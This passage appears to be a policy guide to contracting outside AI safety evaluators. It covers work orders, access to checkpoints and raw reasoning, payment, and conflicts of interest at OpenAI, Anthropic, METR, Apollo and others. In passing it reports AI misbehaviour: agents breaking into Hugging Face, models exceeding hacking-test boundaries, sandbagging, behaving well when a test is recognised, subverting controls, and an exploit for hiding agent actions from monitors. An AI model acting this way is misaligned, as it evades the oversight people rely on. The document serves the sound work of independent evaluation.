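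A master agreement settles the general terms once, so each new job needs only a short work order. The lawyers can negotiate it in a quiet month, when neither side is in a hurry to start. The parties should review it at least once a year because its terms can become outdated. For example, an agreement written when evaluators mostly asked chatbots questions may have no terms for a model that can use the internet.

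The work order still has to be precise. OpenAI lists details that evaluation reports should contain, and most of them also make good headings for a work order. They include the claim being tested, the model version, its tools and safeguards, the number of attempts, the token budget, and the checks for cheating or deliberate underperformance. Settling these in advance prevents arguments midway through a short evaluation, for example over who pays when a test needs ten times as many tokens as planned.

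A retainer pays an evaluator to keep staff available. A master agreement alone doesn't guarantee that anyone will be free when the checkpoint arrives. Launch dates often move, and a team that was free in the first half of the month may have another client in the second half. The drawbacks of a retainer are that the developer also pays for months with little or no work, and the evaluator comes to depend more on the developer's money. The two sides will usually want a master agreement alongside the retainer.

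OpenAI offers all its outside assessors direct payment, credits for using its models, or both, though some decline compensation on principle. It says that payment never depends on the results, but it gives no rates. OpenAI has also published excerpts from its contracts. One is for a "Supplier" who performs services, and another refers to a "Researcher" who publishes noncommercial work.

Unpaid research access avoids price negotiations but still involves paperwork. OpenAI's assessors, for example, all sign non-disclosure agreements. The developer also has less control over timing, because an unpaid research group might reasonably put its own projects first. This makes the route risky if the release decision depends on the group's findings.

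A standing network of individual experts is the quickest way to find specialists. OpenAI invited applications for its Red Teaming Network in 2023. It looked for people with no conflicts of interest and with expertise in fields from chemistry to child safety, and it did not require technical ability. OpenAI pays members for the projects they join, and they usually work under non-disclosure agreements. Members might contribute as little as 5 to 10 hours a year, and OpenAI chooses different people for different models.

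A developer with such a network can assemble a panel of virologists within days because it has already checked who they are. But the network does not replace an evaluation organisation. Its members may have no shared test suite, and someone at the developer has to coordinate them and combine their findings. That person can end up shaping the conclusion, which makes the work less independent.

### An example with 20 business days

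The example below shows how much the contract route can matter. All durations are illustrative assumptions. Release is 20 business days away, and the developer and evaluator finish each step before starting the next.

| Step | Starting cold | With a master agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure agreement | 3 days | Already signed |
| Services agreement or work order | 7 days | 1 day |
| Security set-up | 3 days | 1 day |
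| Testing | **5 days** | **16 days** |
| Review of the report | 2 days | 2 days |
| Total | 20 days | 20 days |

The master agreement increases the time for testing from the five days left by a cold start to 16, without moving the launch. OpenAI also agreed to give SecureBio five days for Astra. In five days, an evaluator could run an existing set of questions and let a few experts probe the model. In 16, it could also try several scaffolds, read the runs and repeat tests that had gone wrong.

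Five extra days of legal work would leave no time for testing in the cold start, compared with 11 days under the master agreement. Seven days for a new services agreement may well be optimistic. In October 2026, OpenAI said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors, according to CNBC, and it named the first four on 16 November. Those contracts were for embedded evaluators, so they were more complicated than a contract for a single test, but OpenAI was under heavy public pressure to finish them.

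The parties can save time by overlapping some steps. Once they have signed the non-disclosure agreement, engineers can do the security set-up while the lawyers negotiate, which would raise the cold start's testing time from five days to eight. The evaluator can also debug its tests on the developer's newest public model before it gets access to the unreleased one. Charnock and colleagues suggest following shared standards, such as AEF-1, so that there is less to negotiate. They also recommend appointing one person at the developer to coordinate the evaluation. An evaluator with five days for testing loses a fifth of that time if it waits a day for someone to fix a broken login.

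Cutting the security set-up itself would be a mistake. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two of its outside testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of hacking tests. It attributed the incidents to how the tests were configured and controlled, combined with the models' growing abilities. Developers sometimes lower a model's safeguards for such tests, so the test environment may be the main thing keeping the model away from other people's computers.

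Both schedules have a serious weakness because the review of the report ends on release day, leaving the developer no time to fix anything. Setting aside five days for fixes would use up all the testing time in the cold start and leave 11 days of testing with a master agreement. To give the evaluator the 20 business days that the EU Code uses as an example, the developer has to begin 35 business days before release when starting cold, or 24 with a master agreement. Adding five days for fixes raises those totals to 40 and 29.

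If a developer discovers the problem 20 days before launch and has no master agreement in place, its best choices are to ask an evaluator it has worked with before, narrow the question until five days are enough, or delay the launch. It could also release the model to a small group of customers first, if it could still contain the danger at that scale.

### Signs of a hurried hire

A developer's rush to hire often shows in the work order before testing starts. One sign is a scope copied from the last model. Ahmad and colleagues report that red-teamers testing GPT-4o, which could hold spoken conversations, caught the model unintentionally imitating the user's voice. A scope copied from a text-only model would not have included a test for that.

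Old technical settings cause similar problems. GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when its scaffold condensed earlier material to keep the important parts available, so an evaluator using an older scaffold without this feature would have underestimated the model. Whoever writes the scope should be able to say what is new about the model and which test covers it.

Another bad sign is that the work order names nobody with the power to act on the findings. Results sent to a general safety mailbox, or to the employee who arranged the contract, may not reach whoever approves the launch. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the outside auditor under the White House Accord reports to the board committee. Such a committee may not meet in the week before a launch, so the work order should also name an executive who can postpone the release, and say how quickly that person will respond to an urgent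 finding.

A due date that is too late may be the easiest fault to spot. If the evaluator's first findings are due after the release, they can't affect the decision to release. A full public report can reasonably appear weeks after the release if the evaluator gives its main findings, before the release, to the person who can stop the launch.

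## Access terms: what the evaluator may see and use

In a work order, "access to the model" could mean anything from using a chat window to working inside the company. Even careful evaluators can reach false conclusions if they have the wrong version of the model, too few runs or nobody to ask, so the contract should list the versions, tools, records and people that the evaluator may use.

### What the access clause should list

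An evaluator who tests only an early checkpoint may wrongly assume that the results hold for the released model, and one who tests only the final checkpoint may miss dangers that arise before release. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a final checkpoint could not have caught this problem, which arose much earlier in development.

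The access clause can ask for both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. OpenAI gave o3's outside testers both, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). Comparing checkpoints can show when a behaviour first appeared.

The evaluator needs a "helpful-only" version of the model, which doesn't refuse requests, because otherwise it may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. It also needs the version with safeguards, to judge how much of the danger would reach customers. The evaluator should be able to turn off the filters that block prompts and answers independently of the other safeguards. If an attack fails with everything turned on, the evaluator may conclude that the model resisted it when a filter blocked it.

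Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading it helps an evaluator distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that refuses or underperforms, as Charnock and colleagues note. Without it, the evaluator may also miss that a model behaved well only because it recognised the test. The contract should specify access to the raw reasoning, because a summary could omit a crucial line. The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gave METR the raw reasoning of their most capable internal models.

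An evaluator who cannot fine-tune the model may conclude that it lacks a dangerous ability that a little extra training would bring out. This matters most when customers will be able to fine-tune the model. According to Charnock and colleagues, AEF-1 recommends giving evaluators fine-tuning access in that case.

An evaluator with a low usage limit can miss rare behaviour. If a model sabotages one task in 1,000, an evaluator limited to 500 runs has a 61% chance of seeing no sabotage, and would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing any. The clause should set the number of requests per minute and the total number of tokens, and specify who pays for them. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs in their current pilot, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

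An evaluator that sees the developer's own test results can notice when its scores are too low. For one evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that its findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an assurance has some value, but it doesn't show how the company tested the model. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers sometimes report only results with safeguards applied, which makes a model look safer than it would be after a jailbreak. The evaluator should also see the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer gives the model. Otherwise it may mistake a refusal caused by one line of instructions for a fixed trait of the model.

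If a developer keeps an evaluator's questions and they end up in training data, the next model may score well because it was trained on them. The EU Code's limits on storing test data guard against this, but a developer that lends out a helpful-only model has good reason to keep a log of its use. The two sides could agree that only the developer's security team may read the log and that the team will delete it on a fixed date. The evaluator should keep its own transcripts, or it may not be able to defend its findings later.

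The clause should name employees the evaluator may question. An evaluator who reads only documents may conclude that staff follow the written procedures. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "tell you what you're missing."

### Terms that protect a short window

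The access window should start on the day the evaluator completes its first successful test run. Otherwise, the developer could start it by sending a password for an interface that does not work yet. If access fails later, each lost business day should add a day to the window. Extra days after the release cannot influence it, so the developer should also promise to delay the release until the extended window ends, or at least to report in the system card that the evaluator ran out of time.

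The developer should tell the evaluator when the checkpoint changes, ideally within one business day, and describe the change. OpenAI warned METR about a possible bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max early enough that METR still had time to collect its main results. An evaluator can prepare by keeping a short set of tests that it can rerun in a few hours.

At release, the developer should state how the tested version differs from the one customers will use, including any further training and any changes to filters, tools or the system prompt. Without this statement, readers may apply the findings to a model that nobody outside the company has tested. A longer testing window can make this problem worse. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change significantly in the 20 business days before release.

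In the table below, "documented" means that at least one developer has provided the item, not that every evaluator can expect it.

| Item | What the clause should specify | Practice or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | The name and date of each, including the launch candidate | Documented for o3 (Future of Life Institute) |
| Helpful-only version | Which checkpoint it comes from and who may use it | Documented for OpenAI's expert panel on GPT-5 |
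| Filters | Which ones the evaluator may turn off | Documented for Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Written reasoning | Raw text for every run | Documented in early 2026 (METR) |
| Fine-tuning | Permitted data and number of training runs | Documented at OpenAI in 2023 (Charnock and colleagues) |
| Usage and computing | Requests per minute, total tokens and who pays | Payment documented (Transluce); guaranteed minimums are a proposal |
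| Internal test results | Scores, methods and any conflicting results | Documented for selected tests (Transluce) |
| Data retention | What each side keeps, who may read it and when they delete it | Limits on the developer in the EU Code; deletion dates are a proposal |
| Staff | Names or roles, and how soon they will reply | Access to approved staff documented for Apollo; reply times are a proposal |
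| Start date | The first successful test run | Proposal |
| Extra days | One for each business day lost, before release | Proposal |
| Checkpoint changes | Notice within one business day | Notice documented for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max; a contractual deadline is a proposal |
| Tested and released versions | A public statement of the differences | Proposal |

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues' January 2026 taxonomy sorts model access by how much of the model's internals an evaluator can see. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs. This can include access to earlier checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the raw reasoning and the ability to turn filters off, so it covers much of what an evaluator needs at short notice.

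Grey-box access adds fine-tuning and some of the numbers behind each answer, such as the probabilities a model calculates for possible next tokens before producing one. An evaluator who can read these probabilities needs fewer runs. If a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time, it could easily be right anywhere from one to five times in ten attempts, but the probabilities would show the 30% directly. They help less when the model reasons at length first, because the probability of the answer then depends on that reasoning.

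An evaluator with white-box access can watch and alter the model's internal activity. It can also see the gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would affect its output, and fine-tune the model towards a chosen goal. These methods can reveal dangerous abilities that prompting misses.

The taxonomy also divides information about the model into minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure. It then combines model access, information and time into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each higher level includes everything in the one below.

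| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the EU Code | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Topics in the training data, system prompt, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and filter responses | Adds internal test methods and more detail on tools and settings | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" | Large jumps in capability |
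| AL3 | Adds internal activity, gradients and full access to filters | Adds full internal test reports, a breakdown of the training data and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

The EU Code requires "appropriate" access but does not define these levels. It describes three standards that could count as appropriate, and Charnock and colleagues matched a level to each. As part of their case for AL1, they note that the Code asks developers to give outside evaluators the least protected versions of a model, with its reasoning, for monitoring after release. They infer that evaluators should get the same access before release, since the security risks are probably similar. This is sensible, but a developer's lawyer could answer that the drafters would have asked for that access before release if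 they had meant to require it. Charnock and colleagues accept that the Code is open to interpretation, and they caution that meeting one of its three standards does not guarantee compliance.

Most of the rushed evaluations on record fall short of even AL1. Even METR's three weeks with GPT-5 came to only 15 business days. A contract that promises "AL1 access" for a five-day test would therefore be misleading. Listing the access, information and time separately is clearer, and Charnock and colleagues allow developers to offer different levels of each.

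Better access can partly make up for a shortage of time. Token probabilities reduce the number of runs needed, and good background information helps an evaluator interpret results faster. But documents are of little use to an evaluator who has no time to read them. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI on site. They had two days at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An evaluator with five days should ask for a helpful-only version, the raw reasoning and a short summary of internal results before asking for the company's files.

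### Security and trade secrets

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. Researchers have shown that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and deeper access might let someone reconstruct parts of the model. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. A leaked list of working jailbreaks would help criminals, and an evaluator who works for several developers might unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time, which is scarce just before a launch.

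Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks. An evaluator can use many of the deeper methods through an interface while the model stays on the developer's servers, or work on site. The developer can issue accounts that expire, limit each person's access to what the job requires, log their activity and have them sign non-disclosure agreements. They therefore consider AL2 "clearly within reach".

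The case for limiting an evaluator's access is strongest when the limits protect trade secrets. Trade secrets are a poor reason to refuse a helpful-only version of the model (one trained without refusals) or the ability to turn off filters, because these reveal little about how the developer built the model. The risk of misuse is a better reason for caution, because a non-disclosure agreement can't undo the leak of a working attack. The developer could still let a few named people use the helpful-only version on the developer's own machines.

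Charnock and colleagues also suggest that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often undergo outside assessments that no law requires. This argument is weaker, because those assessments show that companies find the present, limited access worthwhile, and they might feel differently about white-box access.

Some of the proposed safeguards are also too slow for a rushed evaluation. Secure enclaves are protected computing environments that could let an evaluator run tests without seeing the developer's secrets, but they still require all parties to be online at once and are inefficient for very large computations. Even ordinary measures such as expiring accounts and logs take time to set up, so the parties should agree on them in the master agreement, well before a launch.

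### OpenAI's embedded pilots

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI announced its first four pilots two months later. According to passages from the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), assessors receive some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, "based on what each evaluation needs". These resources include checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

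Apollo has the largest published commitment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. The team is investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. It will examine four claims:

- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
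- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI is to give Apollo's researchers relevant code and datasets, share results from reinforcement learning (training in which the model learns from rewards for its answers) and let them query intermediate checkpoints, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information that is technically infeasible to share, or to protect security or intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. The researchers work on OpenAI's devices and must keep a record of formal conversations, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

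Transluce's pilot is shorter and has a narrower question. Its staff have six weeks on site from early December, including Christmas and New Year, to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). They can use a handful of models, including at least one internal model, and run some of their own tests. They can also read raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. Transluce plans a more complete assessment in early 2027, but the two sides have not settled the details.

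In its first assessment, METR looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can query relevant checkpoints and read records of the model's behaviour and OpenAI's monitoring. It sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, in which METR would examine the company's monitoring. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

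Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its researchers will use the company's own tools to monitor and debug training runs. In January, Charnock and colleagues found no outside evaluator with white-box access to a closed model. Goodfire's pilot may come close to that level of access, but the pilot's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

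OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who work on site, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also selects which of its employees Apollo may discuss confidential matters with, though Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This could deter employees with serious concerns, who may not want the company to know they have spoken up.

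Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take a dispute directly to the committee. Nobody outside OpenAI and its foundation can overrule a refusal, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions, which gives OpenAI a reason to avoid petty refusals. The pilots have separate rules on redactions and on using what employees say.

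### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Transluce said before its pilot began that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Von Arx told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in October, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. Mowshowitz welcomed the voluntary pilots but agreed that they did not meet the promise.

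OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The disagreement became public in early December. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. According to Infobae, Chen said evaluators had the company's largest training run, its transcripts and monitors, and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for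 more. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused.

Both descriptions could be accurate. The largest reinforcement learning run contains an enormous amount of material but is only one part of one model's training. It could help Apollo judge whether that run encouraged subversion, but it could not show whether other models had attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them, which is one of the four claims Apollo set out to examine. Researchers at Nightingale expect Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. A work order can prevent this kind of dispute by naming, for each claim, the models, training stages and dates that the evaluator may examine.

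OpenAI's point about missing standards explains some of the limits, but the company already knows how to give a new employee access to its systems. Its better reasons for treating outsiders differently are that evaluators also work for its rivals, and that internal messages contain secrets and personal matters unrelated to safety. These reasons justify keeping evaluators out of certain channels, but not out of every discussion of model safety.

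METR said in October that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", Mother Jones reports. A developer could apply this standard by listing every system one of its own safety researchers can access, then stating in the contract which of those systems the evaluator will not get and why.

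## Independence terms: payment, conflicts of interest and control of the method

An evaluator with full access may still soften its report if it fears losing the client, hopes to sell the client something else or has let the client choose the tests. The White House Accord offers little help because it calls for independent assessments without defining independence or specifying how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026). The criticism is accurate, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and could profit from stricter standards.

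The two sides therefore have to settle independence in their own contract. They need to agree who pays, whether payment or future work depends on the result, who chooses the method and who writes the conclusions. They should also disclose any other business they do with each other and the personal and financial ties of the people doing the work. An evaluator can be more independent in some of these respects than in others. METR, for example, refuses AI companies' money but shares a research centre with some of their staff.

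### What payment can influence

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the costs of an assessment, accepts no money in other engagements, and states in its public reports which arrangement applied. METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees and relies mainly on donations, of which it raised $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Anthropic pays Accenture directly.

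OpenAI and SecureBio both rule out any payment that depends on the results. Every contract should do the same, but such a clause covers only the current job. Suppose an evaluator earns $300,000 per model and expects to test four models a year for the same developer. If a harsh report makes the developer 25 percentage points more likely to go elsewhere, it costs the evaluator an expected $300,000 in next year's income. That is as much as the evaluator would lose if the developer refused to pay for the report, even though the contract doesn't tie payment to the results.

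Paying an evaluator only its costs weakens this pressure, because the evaluator has no profit to protect. Some pressure remains if those costs include salaries, because the staff still need future work.

An evaluator can replace fees with donations, but it still depends on AI companies for access to unreleased models and could lose that access. METR disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI companies' products give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies", NPR reported.

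A developer can give up some of this power in the contract. It can pay the whole fee into an account held by a third party before testing starts, and promise that the evaluator will receive it even if the findings delay or cancel the launch. It can also commit to a fixed number of jobs and a fixed amount of computing over the next year, and list the only faults that would let it withdraw, such as a security breach. These commitments reduce the developer's flexibility and could leave it with a poor evaluator for a year. A trial job before the longer commitment would reduce that risk.

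| Arrangement | Money | Remaining pressure | Who chooses the method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's outside assessors | Payment, model credits or both; some decline | Hope of more work | The assessor, in independent evaluations | OpenAI |
| SecureBio | Costs in some engagements, nothing in others | Need for access and future funding | SecureBio | SecureBio |
| METR | No payment, but free use of models | Need for access; personal ties | METR | NPR |
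| Accenture at Anthropic | Direct payment by Anthropic | Large separate business with Anthropic | Many details unsettled in September 2026 | Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) |

### Anthropic and Accenture

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Six days later, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Faculty's staff are to evaluate and red-team models, test safeguards and assess whether models act as people intend, with access comparable to an employee's. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, the agreement is not exclusive, so Accenture can do the same work for other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

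Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year, in building capacity for such evaluations. These figures are the companies' expected investments, not Accenture's fee.

Accenture and Anthropic already did a lot of business together. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. In March 2026, Accenture announced a security product that runs on Claude, as NDTV Profit reported. Accenture also expected its work with key AI partners, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to more than double within a year. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

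Accenture therefore has more at stake than its evaluation fee. If Faculty found a serious danger in Claude, Accenture would be publishing bad news about a product it uses heavily and builds into what it sells to its clients. Banning payment that depends on results would not change this. NPR found that the companies' press releases did not address the potential conflict. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases.

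On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They welcomed the companies' interest in embedded evaluators and listed conditions for credible evaluations. An evaluator should keep full editorial control, disclose its conflicts of interest and accept no reward that depends on its findings. AI companies should not own or govern it, and it should have no "other significant commercial business with them". The signatories also wanted protection from retaliation, including funding that would continue if an evaluator reached an unflattering but reasonable conclusion.

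The letter doesn't mention Accenture, but the partnership clearly fails the letter's condition on other business. Anthropic's direct payments don't in themselves breach any of the conditions, because the signatories objected only to payments that depend on the findings.

The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as well as people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio, who all signed in a personal capacity. Some work for organisations that could compete with Accenture for this kind of work, so they had an interest in a rule that excluded large consulting firms. The rule is still sensible, and financial auditors in the United States have worked under a similar one for more than 20 years.

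Anthropic acknowledged the problem with its payments. It said it would fund Accenture directly because of the "importance and urgency of this work", but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. It had proposed this in a policy framework in June. Until such a system exists, Anthropic plans to use different funding arrangements with different evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. METR, for example, was to use its own money. Anthropic also argued that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI would help it evaluate the models.

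Urgency is a good reason to pay the evaluator directly, since no pool exists and waiting for one could have delayed the work for years. It is a weaker reason for choosing Accenture, because although few organisations can supply evaluators on that scale, Anthropic could have started with a smaller one that did not also sell services built on Claude.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could reasonably say that it meets this standard, because it has annual revenue of around $70 billion and could survive losing any single client.

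A client that provides little of a firm's revenue can still be very important to the partners who handle its account. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than auditing. This was less than 1% of Andersen's revenue, but the firm still approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. After Enron collapsed, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit.

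If Anthropic and Accenture want to keep both relationships, they could at least separate them. Faculty's evaluators could report to someone who isn't responsible for sales to or with Anthropic, and their bonuses could be independent of those sales. Accenture could also publish what it earns from the evaluations and from its other work involving Claude, so that readers can judge the size of the conflict.

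### METR's ties to AI companies

METR has no comparable commercial business, but critics have questioned its personal ties and its donors. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, was among those who objected to its links with Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and its staff include former Anthropic employees. METR disclosed that some people working directly on one assessment had close personal relationships with AI company staff.

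In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR's staff would probably fail the legal test of independence for accountants, who generally could not audit people they had lived with or dated. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Better rules on personal ties would not address either of those objections.

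The claims about METR's donors are harder to assess. In a post that drew nearly 5 million views, the writer Kevin Bass alleged that Anthropic shares donated by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help fund foundations that support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* says the outlet did not check the claim. Moskovitz said the shares are entirely in a foundation and bring "no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, head of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, said it had not received the shares. Even if Bass were right, Anthropic would not be paying METR. But a donor whose charitable budget grows with Anthropic's share price still has an interest in the company's success, so METR should disclose any such donor.

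Bak-Coleman (2026) makes the broader criticism, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, that people who invested in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, and was also a founding adviser at Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if investors in oil companies funded the groups that inspected those companies. The argument concerns public trust as much as actual bias, so it doesn't depend on showing that anyone changed a finding.

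METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives and controls its own research methods. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, according to Bak-Coleman, staff should write down the full details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This is a good test, but METR applies it to itself.

METR has also published findings that were probably unwelcome to its hosts. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. This is evidence against the idea that METR simply protects AI companies. It is weaker evidence of how METR would act in harder cases, because OpenAI could patch the monitoring bug quickly, while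 a finding that a model was too dangerous to release would cost it far more.

A strict ban on personal ties might leave almost nobody to do the work. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. A contract could instead exclude anyone who holds shares in the developer, or whose partner or close relative works there, and require public disclosure of weaker ties such as an old job. If the only qualified specialist has a serious conflict, that person can explain the subject to the team while someone else scores the tests and writes the findings.

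METR has had six staff with broad access at Anthropic since October. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This safeguard protects Anthropic's secrets and makes it harder for those researchers to influence the assessment.

### Cooling-off periods and job offers

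When evaluators finish working inside a developer, as in OpenAI's embedded pilots, a cooling-off period can bar them from taking certain other jobs for a fixed time. CNA reports that AI companies worry these evaluators could take confidential information to rivals, which is the main reason developers want cooling-off periods.

The public has a different reason to want limits on AI developers hiring their evaluators. An evaluator who hopes to work for OpenAI may hesitate to report findings that would embarrass it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act addresses a similar problem in auditing. If a company hires a member of its audit team as chief executive or for a senior finance post, the audit firm cannot audit that company for a year. This penalizes the company and the audit firm, which can both control whether the hire happens.

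An evaluation contract could borrow that idea. A developer that hired someone from the evaluation team within a year would have to disclose the hire and use a different organisation for its next assessment. This rule would leave individuals free to change jobs, which matters because some places restrict agreements that prevent it. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, courts generally won't enforce contracts that stop people from working for a competitor.

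A cooling-off period that protects only the developer's secrets could do harm. Suppose that OpenAI's agreement with Transluce barred everyone in the six-week pilot from working on a rival's models for a year. Transluce would lose them for its other evaluations for more than eight times the length of the pilot, and a small evaluator could take on few such contracts. The agreement would do less damage if it barred them only from building models for a rival and let them keep evaluating rivals' models under strict confidentiality.

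The contract should also ban talks about investment or a takeover during the assessment and for a fixed time afterwards, or at least state that the assessor can no longer claim to be independent once such talks begin. An evaluator's owners could make a fortune from a takeover, so a harsh report during negotiations could cost them far more than any evaluation fee. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion, but that Goodfire turned it down.

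Some evaluators also sell products. For example, Apollo became a for-profit company in January 2026. Apollo Research (2026) said it had raised money from investors and was building tools to monitor AI agents, initially for companies at the forefront of developing or using them. If a developer became an important customer for those tools, Apollo would have the kind of commercial conflict the open letter warns about. It could also face an awkward choice if an assessment found that a developer needed better monitoring, since Apollo sells monitoring.

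Apollo has tried to protect its mission by reserving one of its three board seats for a director independent of the company and its funders. Daniel Kokotajlo was the first to hold the seat. The independent director can put the mission before profit but has only one of three votes, so a contract with Apollo should still require the company to disclose its sales to the developer.

### Who chooses the method and writes the conclusions

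A developer can also shape an evaluation without paying for it, by deciding what the evaluator examines. OpenAI describes its independent evaluations as open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods. But in the embedded pilots, OpenAI chose the training run that METR examines, so an evaluator that uses its own methods may not have chosen what to evaluate.

The contract should let the evaluator decide which tests to run, how to score them and when it has enough evidence. The developer should still be able to object to a dangerous experiment or point out that a test uses its interface incorrectly. If the developer objects for any other reason, the evaluator can record the objection and carry on. The contract should also let the evaluator add tests when an early result looks worrying. Otherwise, the developer could refuse them as outside the agreed scope.

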